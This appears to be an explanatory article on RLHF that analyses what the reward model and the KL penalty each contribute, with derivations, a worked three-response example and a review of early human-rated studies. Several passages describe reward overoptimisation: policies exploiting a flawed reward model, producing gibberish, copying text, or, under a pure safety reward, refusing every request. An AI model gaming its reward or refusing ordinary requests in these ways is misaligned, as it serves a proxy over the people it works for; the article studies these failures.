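# Reward models and KL regularisation in RLHF: what each contributes to language model quality

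## How RLHF turns preferences into a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a separate network called the reward model learns to predict which response they would choose. The language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Most versions add a penalty that grows as the language model's behaviour moves away from that of the starting model, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The reward and the penalty act in the same training run, so it is hard to tell from a finished model which of them made it better.

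A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. RLHF addresses this mismatch. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) described a pipeline that became the usual template, which they used to train InstructGPT from GPT-3.

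### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example responses. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and judge responses, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts to imitate the written ones. Reinforcement learning starts from this SFT model. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and KL is measured against a frozen copy of the SFT model, called the reference policy. The team chose its final SFT model by reward model score, so the baseline for later comparisons had already benefited slightly from the reward model.

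Labellers then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. Most of the ranked responses came from SFT models, so the reward model learned mainly from text like the starting model's. Comparisons have a practical advantage over numerical ratings, because when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried ratings from 1 to 10 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, they found that labellers' scores drifted as the policy's output changed during training.

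A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns choices into scores. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual rewriting, in which the strength is the exponential of an unbounded score r. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂:

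$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The reward model trains to make the labellers' actual choices probable. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the reward model scores two responses 2.0 and 1.0, it predicts that a labeller will prefer the first with probability σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss on this pair is about 0.31. If the labeller picks the other response, the loss is about 1.31, and the training step moves the two scores towards each other. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same probability. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' own demonstrations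 had an average score of zero.

The formula simplifies how people choose. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, fitted it to people's choices between short video clips of simulated behaviour. They added a constant rate of rater error because people sometimes pick the wrong clip, however large the difference between the two. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the formula as the binary logit model of choice and raises a different problem. Each response gets a single score even though people may want different things, so the fitting procedure determines how much each group's wishes count without anyone having chosen those weights.

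The reward model is usually the SFT model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups to test how well reward models generalise to new labellers. Their models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of an unseen group 69.6% of the time. Two labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice nearly as well as another labeller would. This accuracy applies to responses like those in the training data, and may not hold once reinforcement learning changes the responses.

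### Training the policy

The last stage needs no new human labels. The InstructGPT policy received about 31,000 prompts, wrote responses, and obtained a score for each from the reward model. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed for simulated robots and video games. PPO samples a batch of outputs and estimates for each action (here, each token) whether it led to more or less reward than expected. That estimate is the advantage, A. The algorithm then makes tokens with positive advantage more probable and tokens with negative advantage less so. Repeated updates on one batch can wreck a policy, so PPO takes the ratio ρ of a token's new probability to its old one and maximises

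$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% within one round of updates brings no further gain.

Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping, and found it somewhat worse on seven robotics tasks (a normalised score of 0.74 at best, against 0.82). That penalty should not be confused with the one in RLHF. It compares each policy with its immediate predecessor, which limits the length of a step, and a long run of short steps can still end far from the start. The RLHF penalty always measures from the same frozen reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It changes the reward for a response to

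$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where π is the policy in training and β, the penalty coefficient, sets the price of moving away.

A reward model can also improve output without policy training. In best-of-n sampling, an unchanged model generates n responses to a prompt, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. Because the method uses no KL penalty either, it is a useful comparison for judging what the reward model can do alone.

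### What KL divergence measures

Let the trained policy write a response, and ask how many times more probable that response was under the trained policy than under the reference policy. Take the logarithm of the ratio, and average over many responses. The result is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

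With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because the average is taken over the trained policy's own responses. As a result, it stays small when the policy merely narrows the reference's range of responses, but becomes large when the policy often writes what the reference would hardly ever write. A policy that dropped responses that make up half of the reference's probability and kept the rest in proportion would be only log 2 ≈ 0.7 nats away. A policy that always gave one response that the reference gives once in a thousand tries would be 6.9 nats away.

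Nobody can compute the KL divergence exactly, because it is an average over all possible responses. Ziegler and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and continuations of 24 tokens, which allows more than 10¹¹² different continuations. In practice, one samples a response from the policy and computes the probability that the policy and the reference model each give to every token. Suppose the policy gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, and the reference gave them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 1.10, and their sum, 1.79 nats, is this response's contribution to the average. Lambert implements this in a few lines of code in *Lecture 10* of his post-training course, and notes that a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

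*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that the estimate is right on average but noisy, and that it can be negative even though the true divergence never is. In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) compared this estimator with an alternative that is never negative, $(s-1)-\log s$, where s is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. On two normal distributions with a true divergence of 0.005, the plain estimator's standard deviation was 20 times the true value and the alternative's was 1.4 times. At a true divergence of 0.5, they were 2 times and 1.7 times. The choice of estimator therefore matters most when the policy has barely moved. At several nats, an average over thousands of responses should be tolerably accurate with either estimator, though every published KL distance is still an estimate.

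### Where the penalty came from

KL control is a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises reward while staying close to a prior policy. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to a neural network that had learned to write melodies from data. Their reward encoded rules of music theory, and a frozen copy of the network supplied the prior. They doubted that the rules captured everything that makes a melody pleasing, and wanted the rest to come from what the network had already learned. They also used the method to generate drug-like molecules.

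Ziegler and colleagues combined this penalty with human preferences and a pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The tasks were to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. They used the KL penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In the style tasks, where raters judged only style, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent. To show what happens without the penalty, they trained a policy only on a sentiment classifier's score. The classifier rated the output 99.97% positive, but the output was gibberish that repeated words like "instantly" and "easily". Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness also produced gibberish, so encouraging variety was not enough without keeping the policy close to a model of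 English.

They also found that fixing β does not fix the distance. Runs that shared a β and differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. Their remedy for some experiments was a controller that adjusts β during training to reach a chosen KL target:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

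With the target of 10 nats used for cheerful continuations, a measured KL of 15 nats gives an error of 0.5. The clip cuts that to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. A KL of 9 nats lowers β by 1%. The controller in effect replaces a fixed β with a fixed KL target, and the two need not give the same results. According to Lambert, practitioners have since returned to a small constant β or, in many recipes for reasoning models, dropped the KL term.

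### Three ways to measure quality

Judging whether RLHF improved a model requires a measure of quality other than the reward it was trained on. The most direct is a win rate, which is how often people prefer one model's responses to another's. But people disagree about which response is better. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers is close to the 73% that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found among themselves when comparing summaries for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Raters can also consistently favour the wrong thing. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news, yet labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers' explanation was that copying is quick to check for, so labellers in a hurry could treat it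 as a sign of accuracy. An evaluation cannot expose this kind of habit when the same labellers also supplied the training comparisons, as they did here.

Length is a subtler confound. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the preference for their model's summaries over human-written ones fell by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%. In the InstructGPT study, the judges had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted.

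A cheaper way to evaluate the trained model is to use another language model as the judge. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the summarisation pipeline with open models and used GPT-3.5 to compare the summaries with human-written ones. A model judge can score thousands of pairs overnight, but it can also favour longer answers or the answer shown first. If it learned from preference data like the reward model's, the two may also make the same mistakes, in which case training that reinforces those mistakes would raise the win rate.

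The last option replaces human labellers with a model for the length of an experiment. The researcher names some scoring model the gold reward, treats its score as true quality, and uses it to label the comparisons from which an ordinary reward model learns. This measure of quality is then available for every response at every stage of training, at almost no cost. Ziegler and colleagues ran an early version with their sentiment classifier as a mock labeller, and found that 20,000 to 60,000 comparisons let a policy score nearly as well on the classifier as one trained on it directly. But the gold reward is also a model, and a high score from it doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the result. When human labellers compared a policy trained on the classifier with one trained on 5,000 human comparisons, they preferred the latter in 77% of contexts. Gold-reward experiments can show how a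 learned reward diverges from the gold reward it imitates, but researchers must check separately how closely the gold reward matches human preferences.

Ziegler and colleagues also accidentally observed the separate effects of the reward and the KL penalty when a bug in their code reversed the sign of both. They wrote that reversing the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text. Instead, the model wrote fluent, sexually explicit text, which labellers had been told to rate very low. In that run, the penalty kept the text fluent while the reward determined its content. This suggests that the two play similar roles in ordinary training, but it is only one accident, and the reward was reversed. Normally, the reward and penalty work together, and human raters see only the combined result. If raters prefer an RLHF model to the model it started from, their preference doesn't show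 which part was responsible.

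## What the reward and the KL penalty each do in the objective

Part of the question has an exact answer on paper, because a short formula gives the best possible policy for any reward model and any β. For a prompt x, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

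### The optimal policy

Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one average. Taking out a factor of −β gives

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The average would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It isn't quite one, because its values over all responses add up to some number Z(x) instead of 1. Dividing by Z(x) corrects this and defines a new policy:

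$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In terms of π*, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when the policy equals π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the optimum. Lambert calls π* the "reward-tilted reference". It multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

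Like the KL divergence, Z(x) is impossible to calculate exactly for a language model. A training run therefore has to approach π* by sampling and small updates, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats PPO as one approximate optimiser for this objective. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses the last equation to argue that the penalised reward is a sensible score for comparing training methods, because it falls as the policy's divergence from π* grows. That score depends on the reward model's ratings, so it measures how well a method optimises but gives little indication of whether people would like the result.

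### What the formula implies

A constant reward multiplies the probability of every response by the same factor, which normalisation cancels, so the optimal policy is the reference policy. The KL penalty alone therefore yields no gain over the SFT model, and any improvement in the optimal policy must come from differences in reward between responses.

As β goes to zero, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that a perfect reward model would not prevent it, because maximising expected reward leaves no probability on a second-best response.

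If several responses tie for the top score, a very small β keeps them in the proportions they had under the reference policy. With β at zero, every mixture of them scores equally well, so the objective no longer favours those proportions. Korbak's blog version of the paper, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, shows samples from a model whose reward was 1 for any text containing the word "Paris" and 0 otherwise. Trained without a KL penalty, the model repeated the word as often as it could, although repetition earned no extra reward. In theory, a tiny penalty would have produced the model's ordinary range of sentences about Paris.

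The reward and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the reward is known. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tried values from 0.03 to 0.15 for standard KL penalties. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients as high as 500 because its reward was a negative mean squared error of large magnitude.

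For a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula, the exponential of the difference between two responses' scores is the odds that a labeller prefers the first to the second. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by the labellers' odds at β = 1, and by the tenth power of the labellers' odds at β = 0.1. If labellers prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, and the reference policy gives the two equally often, the optimal policy chooses A over B 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe the end point of this trend as a policy that ignores minority preferences.

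Inconsistent labelling also makes the penalty stronger relative to the reward. Noisy choices shrink the differences between learned scores, so a fixed β holds the policy closer to the reference. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives the same dependence for DPO, a method that uses the formula for π* to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In DPO, the effective β is the KL coefficient divided by the scale of the labellers' noise.

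### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is dull, B is good, and C is bad but scores highly because of an error in the reward model. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and −4, but the flawed reward model scores them 0, 1 and 4. A corrected reward model gives all three their true rewards.

| Policy | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward | KL distance (nats) |
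|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.700 | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.30 (flawed) | 0.295 | 0 |
| Flawed, β = 1.5 | 0.540 | 0.449 | 0.011 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Flawed, β = 1 | 0.447 | 0.519 | 0.035 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Flawed, β = 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.375 | 0.506 | 2.40 | −1.65 | 3.03 |
| Corrected, β = 1.5 | 0.546 | 0.454 | <0.001 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Corrected, β = 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.759 | <0.001 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

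For example, with the flawed reward model at β = 0.5, the three multipliers are e⁰ = 1, e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁸ ≈ 2,981. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.70, 2.21 and 2.98, which add up to Z = 5.89. Dividing each product by Z gives the probabilities in that row of the table. The expected true reward is 0.375 − 4 × 0.506 ≈ −1.65.

With the flawed reward model, a moderate penalty improves the policy because most of the probability that shifts moves from A to B. The true reward peaks at about 0.41, near β = 1.3. As β falls below that, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is overoptimisation. The reference policy makes C 299 times less likely than B, and this factor is the same at every β. The reward model multiplies the probability of C relative to B by exp(3/β), which is 7 at β = 1.5, 20 at β = 1 and 403 at β = 0.5. C therefore becomes more likely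 than B once β drops below about 0.53.

The penalty can limit the damage from the error in C's score, but with the flawed reward model, no value of β gives a result above 0.41. Correcting that one score raises the result to 0.76 at β = 0.5, and a smaller β would bring it close to 1. The example deliberately includes a serious error on a rare response, so it shows what can happen but doesn't indicate how often it does.

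### The Bayesian reading

The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues take the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. In their appendix, the reward is the logarithm of the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as "this text is inoffensive". Conditioning the reference policy on that event gives the optimal policy at β = 1. If one text is inoffensive with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, conditioning multiplies the odds of the first relative to the second by nine. At β = 0.5 the probabilities are squared, so the factor is 81. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a weak penalty amounts to updating as if the observation were close to "absolute truth", while a strong one keeps the update modest.

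Ordinary reward models fit this description less well because their scores come from comparisons and are not log-probabilities of any event. This is presumably why *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes a generalised Bayes update with a "pseudo-likelihood". The mathematics also doesn't guarantee that the evidence is sound. In the three-response example, the flawed reward model provides very strong evidence for the worst response, so the update makes that response more probable.

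Korbak and colleagues credit the success of the method to minimising a KL divergence, "not the reward maximisation aspect". They argue that reward maximisation without a KL term degenerates, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. The divergence they mean is the one from π*, which already contains the reward, so their claim doesn't favour the KL penalty over the reward model. If the reward were constant, minimising this divergence would return the reference policy unchanged. Their argument is about which mathematical framework best describes RLHF, and it doesn't settle how much credit the reward model and the penalty each deserve.

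They also admit that their account doesn't explain a regularity that Bai and colleagues had found at Anthropic, where the expected reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL distance during training. The closed form gives such a relation for small moves away from the reference policy. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards under the reference policy, a weak tilt raises the expected reward by about σ²/β and produces a KL distance of about σ²/(2β²) nats. Eliminating β shows that the expected reward rises by about σ√(2·KL). The relation concerns the reward that the policy trains on, so it holds for a flawed reward model too.

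Readers of the blog version disagreed about whether closeness to the reference is valuable in itself. One argued that a model should usually give whichever answer looks best, and that the reward should include variety if people want it. On this view, the penalty temporarily keeps the policy exploring and slows its change enough for the reward model to keep up. Another replied that human feedback on hard questions, such as whether a claim is true, may never become reliable, in which case staying near the original distribution remains a safeguard. Korbak thought the answer depended on whether one wants a decision-maker or a model of human text.

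### The case for the constraint

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that the KL constraint should be part of the goal. A policy that only maximises a safety reward, for instance, tends to refuse every request. They illustrate this with two-dimensional data in several clusters and a reward that increases steadily to the right. A strong penalty shifts the data to the right while keeping their structure, but as the penalty approaches zero, the data shift without limit.

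Their analysis also shows how errors in the reward model interact with the penalty. Let r* be the true reward, r̂ the learned one, π̂ the optimal policy for r̂, and π any policy to compare it with. If J now uses the true reward, then

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^* - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

The first term on the right is how much the reward model undervalues the comparison policy's responses. The second is how much it overvalues the trained policy's responses, which depends on β as well as on the reward model. In the example, the flawed model overrates C by 8 points. Under the reference policy, which gives C once in a thousand responses, that error averages 0.008. Under the trained policy, it averages 0.09 at β = 1.5 and 4.05 at β = 0.5. The error on C is the same in each case, but a weaker penalty lets the policy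 give C more often.

This is a good argument for a constraint whenever the reward is incomplete or partly wrong, as every learned reward so far has been. It doesn't show that KL distance from the SFT model is the best constraint, or how much a constraint would still be needed if the reward itself covered helpfulness and variety.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that the penalty lets a model learn from fewer samples. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the optimum grows as 1/ε² without the penalty but, for small enough ε, only as 1/ε with it. When the penalty makes the objective curve smoothly around its optimum, a small error in the learned reward moves the policy only slightly, and the loss grows with the square of the error. Without a penalty, the same error can switch the policy to a different response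 altogether. However, ε measures the shortfall from the best *penalised* objective. The theorem shows that this constrained target is easier to reach, but people might still prefer a policy further from the reference model. The paper's lower bound also implies that the advantage disappears once β is as small as ε.

### Experiments that can separate the two

The most direct test of the reward model is to replace it and keep β fixed. This shows what the replacement does in a given training recipe, but the new model may score on a different scale, which amounts to changing β. Researchers can rescale both models to have the same spread over the reference policy's responses, but even that doesn't equalise how far the policies move. The flawed and corrected models in the example have nearly the same standard deviation under the reference policy, 0.47 and 0.48, yet at β = 0.5 the flawed model moves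 the policy 3.03 nats and the corrected model moves it 0.45. The improvement from −1.65 to 0.76 therefore comes from both a better target and a shorter move.

Varying β with a fixed reward model tests the effect of the KL penalty. Ackermann and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts, using a large reward model as the gold reward and plotting its score against KL distance. This kind of experiment shows how far a policy can usefully be optimised against one particular reward model, but not how much the reward model contributes, since every run uses the same one. The best β for that reward model also may not suit another.

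Even with β = 0, the learning rate, the number of updates and PPO's clipping all limit how far the policy moves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes stopping a run at a chosen KL distance as an implicit form of the same regularisation. When a controller adjusts β to reach a KL target, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes as common, the experiment varies the KL budget instead of β.

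Comparing policies at equal KL distance from the reference separates the effect of the direction in which they moved from the effect of how far they moved. In the example, the flawed model at β = 1 and the corrected model at β ≈ 0.77 both move the policy 0.21 nats, but the expected true rewards are 0.38 and 0.61. The gap of 0.23 is due to the direction, which the reward model determines. Comparing a penalised run with an unpenalised one stopped at the same distance can likewise test whether an explicit penalty does anything beyond limiting distance. Neither comparison identifies the best distance. Two policies at the same KL distance can also have changed in quite different ways, and longer responses can accumulate more KL because it adds up over tokens.

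All these designs assume that the training procedure stays the same, but Ackermann and colleagues found a case where changing it affected quality even though the reward model and the theoretical optimum were the same. They periodically reset the reference policy to the current policy. If each stage reached its optimum, the tilts would multiply, and the result after k stages would equal that of a single run with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. They compared resets at β = 0.3 with an ordinary run at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps the proxy rewards were similar, as the formula predicts, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. Lowering β by the same schedule without moving the reference improved the gold reward, but not to the level reached with resets. They attribute the difference to long training within each stage, which leads to regions where small changes in the policy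 barely affect the reward and where the reward model is more accurate. The test used only one small model on one task.

The most informative design trains a policy for every combination of reward model and penalty. Ackermann and colleagues came close to this when they repeated their whole pipeline three times on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4.1-Nano as the judge. An ordinary KL penalty gave win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% against reference responses, while resets gave 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%. Resets did worse in the first repetition and better in the third, where the reward model was the most accurate. But there were only three repetitions, and each also had its own SFT model, so the reward model was not the only difference between them.

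In the example, a clean crossed experiment would find that going from the flawed reward model at β = 0.5 to the corrected one at β = 1.5 raises the expected true reward by 2.10. Correcting the reward model first adds 2.41, and raising β then subtracts 0.31, whereas raising β first adds 2.05 and leaves 0.05 for the correction. The experiment can show which change helps more from a given starting point, but the reward model's share of the total depends on the order of the changes.

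## What human raters preferred in the early RLHF studies

The human evaluations that established RLHF date from 2020 to 2022, and the models they tested have since been replaced. They still matter here because paid human raters judged the outputs, and because a few of the experiments changed either the reward or the KL penalty while keeping the other fixed. The best-known results compare a finished RLHF model with a supervised one, so they measure the combined gain from the reward and the penalty, along with the effects of several other things that changed at the same time.

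### The combined gain

Stiennon and colleagues trained models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They hired labellers through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, dismissed the weakest, and released about 65,000 comparisons. In the main evaluation, labellers compared a model's summary with the poster's own. They preferred the smaller RLHF model's summary 61% of the time, and that of a supervised model ten times its size 43% of the time. Labellers also scored single summaries from 1 to 7. They gave a 7 to 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries, against 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' summaries. The clearest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information the summary includes.

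Length explains about a third of the gap between the RLHF and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters. Another part may come from extra human work, since labelling the comparisons took thousands of hours and the supervised models received no equivalent work. A fair test would have required people to spend similar hours writing good summaries for the supervised model to imitate, but the team could not afford it.

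The gain carried over to news articles, which the reward model had never trained on. When the Reddit-trained models summarised these articles, labellers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model an average of 5.25 out of 7 and its supervised counterpart 4.41. A supervised model of the same size trained on news summaries scored 5.4, and its summaries were much longer (300 characters on average, against 175).

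Ouyang and colleagues evaluated models on prompts from customers of OpenAI's API instead of on summarisation. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points, a 95% confidence interval), and to GPT-3 with carefully chosen examples in its prompt 71% of the time (±4). Neither figure isolates the effect of RLHF, because GPT-3 had received no supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The relevant comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time (±2). Labellers who had contributed no training data had similar preferences, so the model had probably learned more than the particular preferences of those who had.

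Even the 73% does not strictly compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. The SFT baseline was trained for 16 passes through the demonstrations, while the reinforcement learning run started from a different SFT model, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. InstructGPT's objective also had a third term, discussed below, that rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text. The labellers' instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first in the training comparisons to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

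In the summarisation study, the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model beat the smaller one, but each policy was trained against a reward model of its own size, so either the larger policy or the larger reward model could be responsible. InstructGPT used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model and KL coefficient (β = 0.02) for policies of every size, so differences between those policies are not due to the reward model. Even the smallest, at 1.3 billion parameters, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

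Huang and colleagues reproduced the summarisation results with open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using four random seeds per size and the same learning rate throughout. The win rate over the human-written reference summaries rose with model size, and the two larger models beat the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released. This is good evidence that other researchers can make the method work, but weaker evidence about how much each component contributes, because the SFT model, reward model and policy again increased in size together. The reward models learned from the original human comparisons, but GPT-3.5 judged the final summaries, so the replication adds no new human ratings of the policies.

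### Changing the reward at a fixed distance

The cleanest human-rated test of the reward used best-of-n sampling instead of reinforcement learning. Stiennon and colleagues drew n summaries from one supervised model, with n as high as 2,048, and kept the one that scored highest. They scored the summaries with either ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, or one of three reward models, including an earlier version trained on about three quarters as much data. As n grew, labellers' preference for the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower rate, than their preference for those chosen by any of the reward models.

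This design avoids two of the problems with comparing reward models under a fixed β. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter that ROUGE and a reward model use different scales. The KL distance from the original model is also the same for every rule, as long as ties are rare:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The KL divergence from best-of-n sampling is 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 and 6.6 for n = 2,048. Two scoring rules with the same n therefore move the output distribution equally far from the original model, so any difference in labellers' ratings comes from which outputs each rule selects.

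ROUGE is a weak baseline, though. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised models and about 50% of pairs from the RLHF model, which is chance level. The experiment shows that a learned reward beats a poor hand-made one at equal distance, but the early studies have mostly indirect evidence of how much a good reward model gains over a mediocre one.

Some of that evidence concerns how accurately reward models predict labellers' choices. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and doubling the model's size added about 1.8. In *WebGPT*, which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gained about 1.8 points from doubling the data but only 0.4 from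 doubling the size. Neither scaling result includes human ratings of policies trained against the better and worse reward models, so it is unclear whether the extra accuracy improved the output. The InstructGPT study hints that it may not have. Reward models of 175 billion parameters could reach a lower validation loss but were unstable to train, and Ouyang and colleagues reported, without giving figures, that 6-billion-parameter ones produced equally strong policies in preliminary experiments.

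Human labelling also changed between the two summarisation projects. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers mostly copied sentences because their labellers rewarded copying. Stiennon and colleagues collected comparisons in large batches, trained the labellers in detail, and continually checked that labellers and researchers agreed. In summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, 46% of word pairs also appeared in the original post, slightly fewer than the 49% for its supervised counterpart. Both projects used a KL penalty, so it can't explain why copying largely disappeared. Better labels are a plausible explanation, but the models were also several times larger and the training procedure had changed in other ways.

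A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model could still rank the policy's summaries about as well as a person could after the policy had moved 14 nats of KL divergence from the supervised model. It agreed with labellers 70% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised model of the same size, and 62% of the time on pairs from the RLHF model. Agreement between two labellers also fell, from 71% to 60% (with a standard error of about 6 points on the second figure), so the RLHF model's summaries may have been harder to tell apart. The test only compares summaries from the same policy, however, so it would not detect a reward model that overrated all of the policy's summaries by the same amount.

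### Using the reward model without training the policy

In the WebGPT experiments, Nakano and colleagues compared two ways of using the same reward model. They started with a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with a text-based browser. They trained the reward model on about 16,000 comparisons between answers and kept another 5,500 for evaluation. They then either trained the fine-tuned model further using PPO with a KL penalty, or left it unchanged and used best-of-n sampling.

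With the 175-billion-parameter models, raters preferred the best of 64 answers over a single answer from the supervised model 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answer over the supervised model's 58% of the time. Combining PPO with best-of-n was little better than best-of-n alone. Raters also preferred the best-of-64 answers over the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that human feedback was essential, since they wouldn't expect a model that only imitates its demonstrators to beat them. They acknowledged, though, that an imitator might do so by being less erratic.

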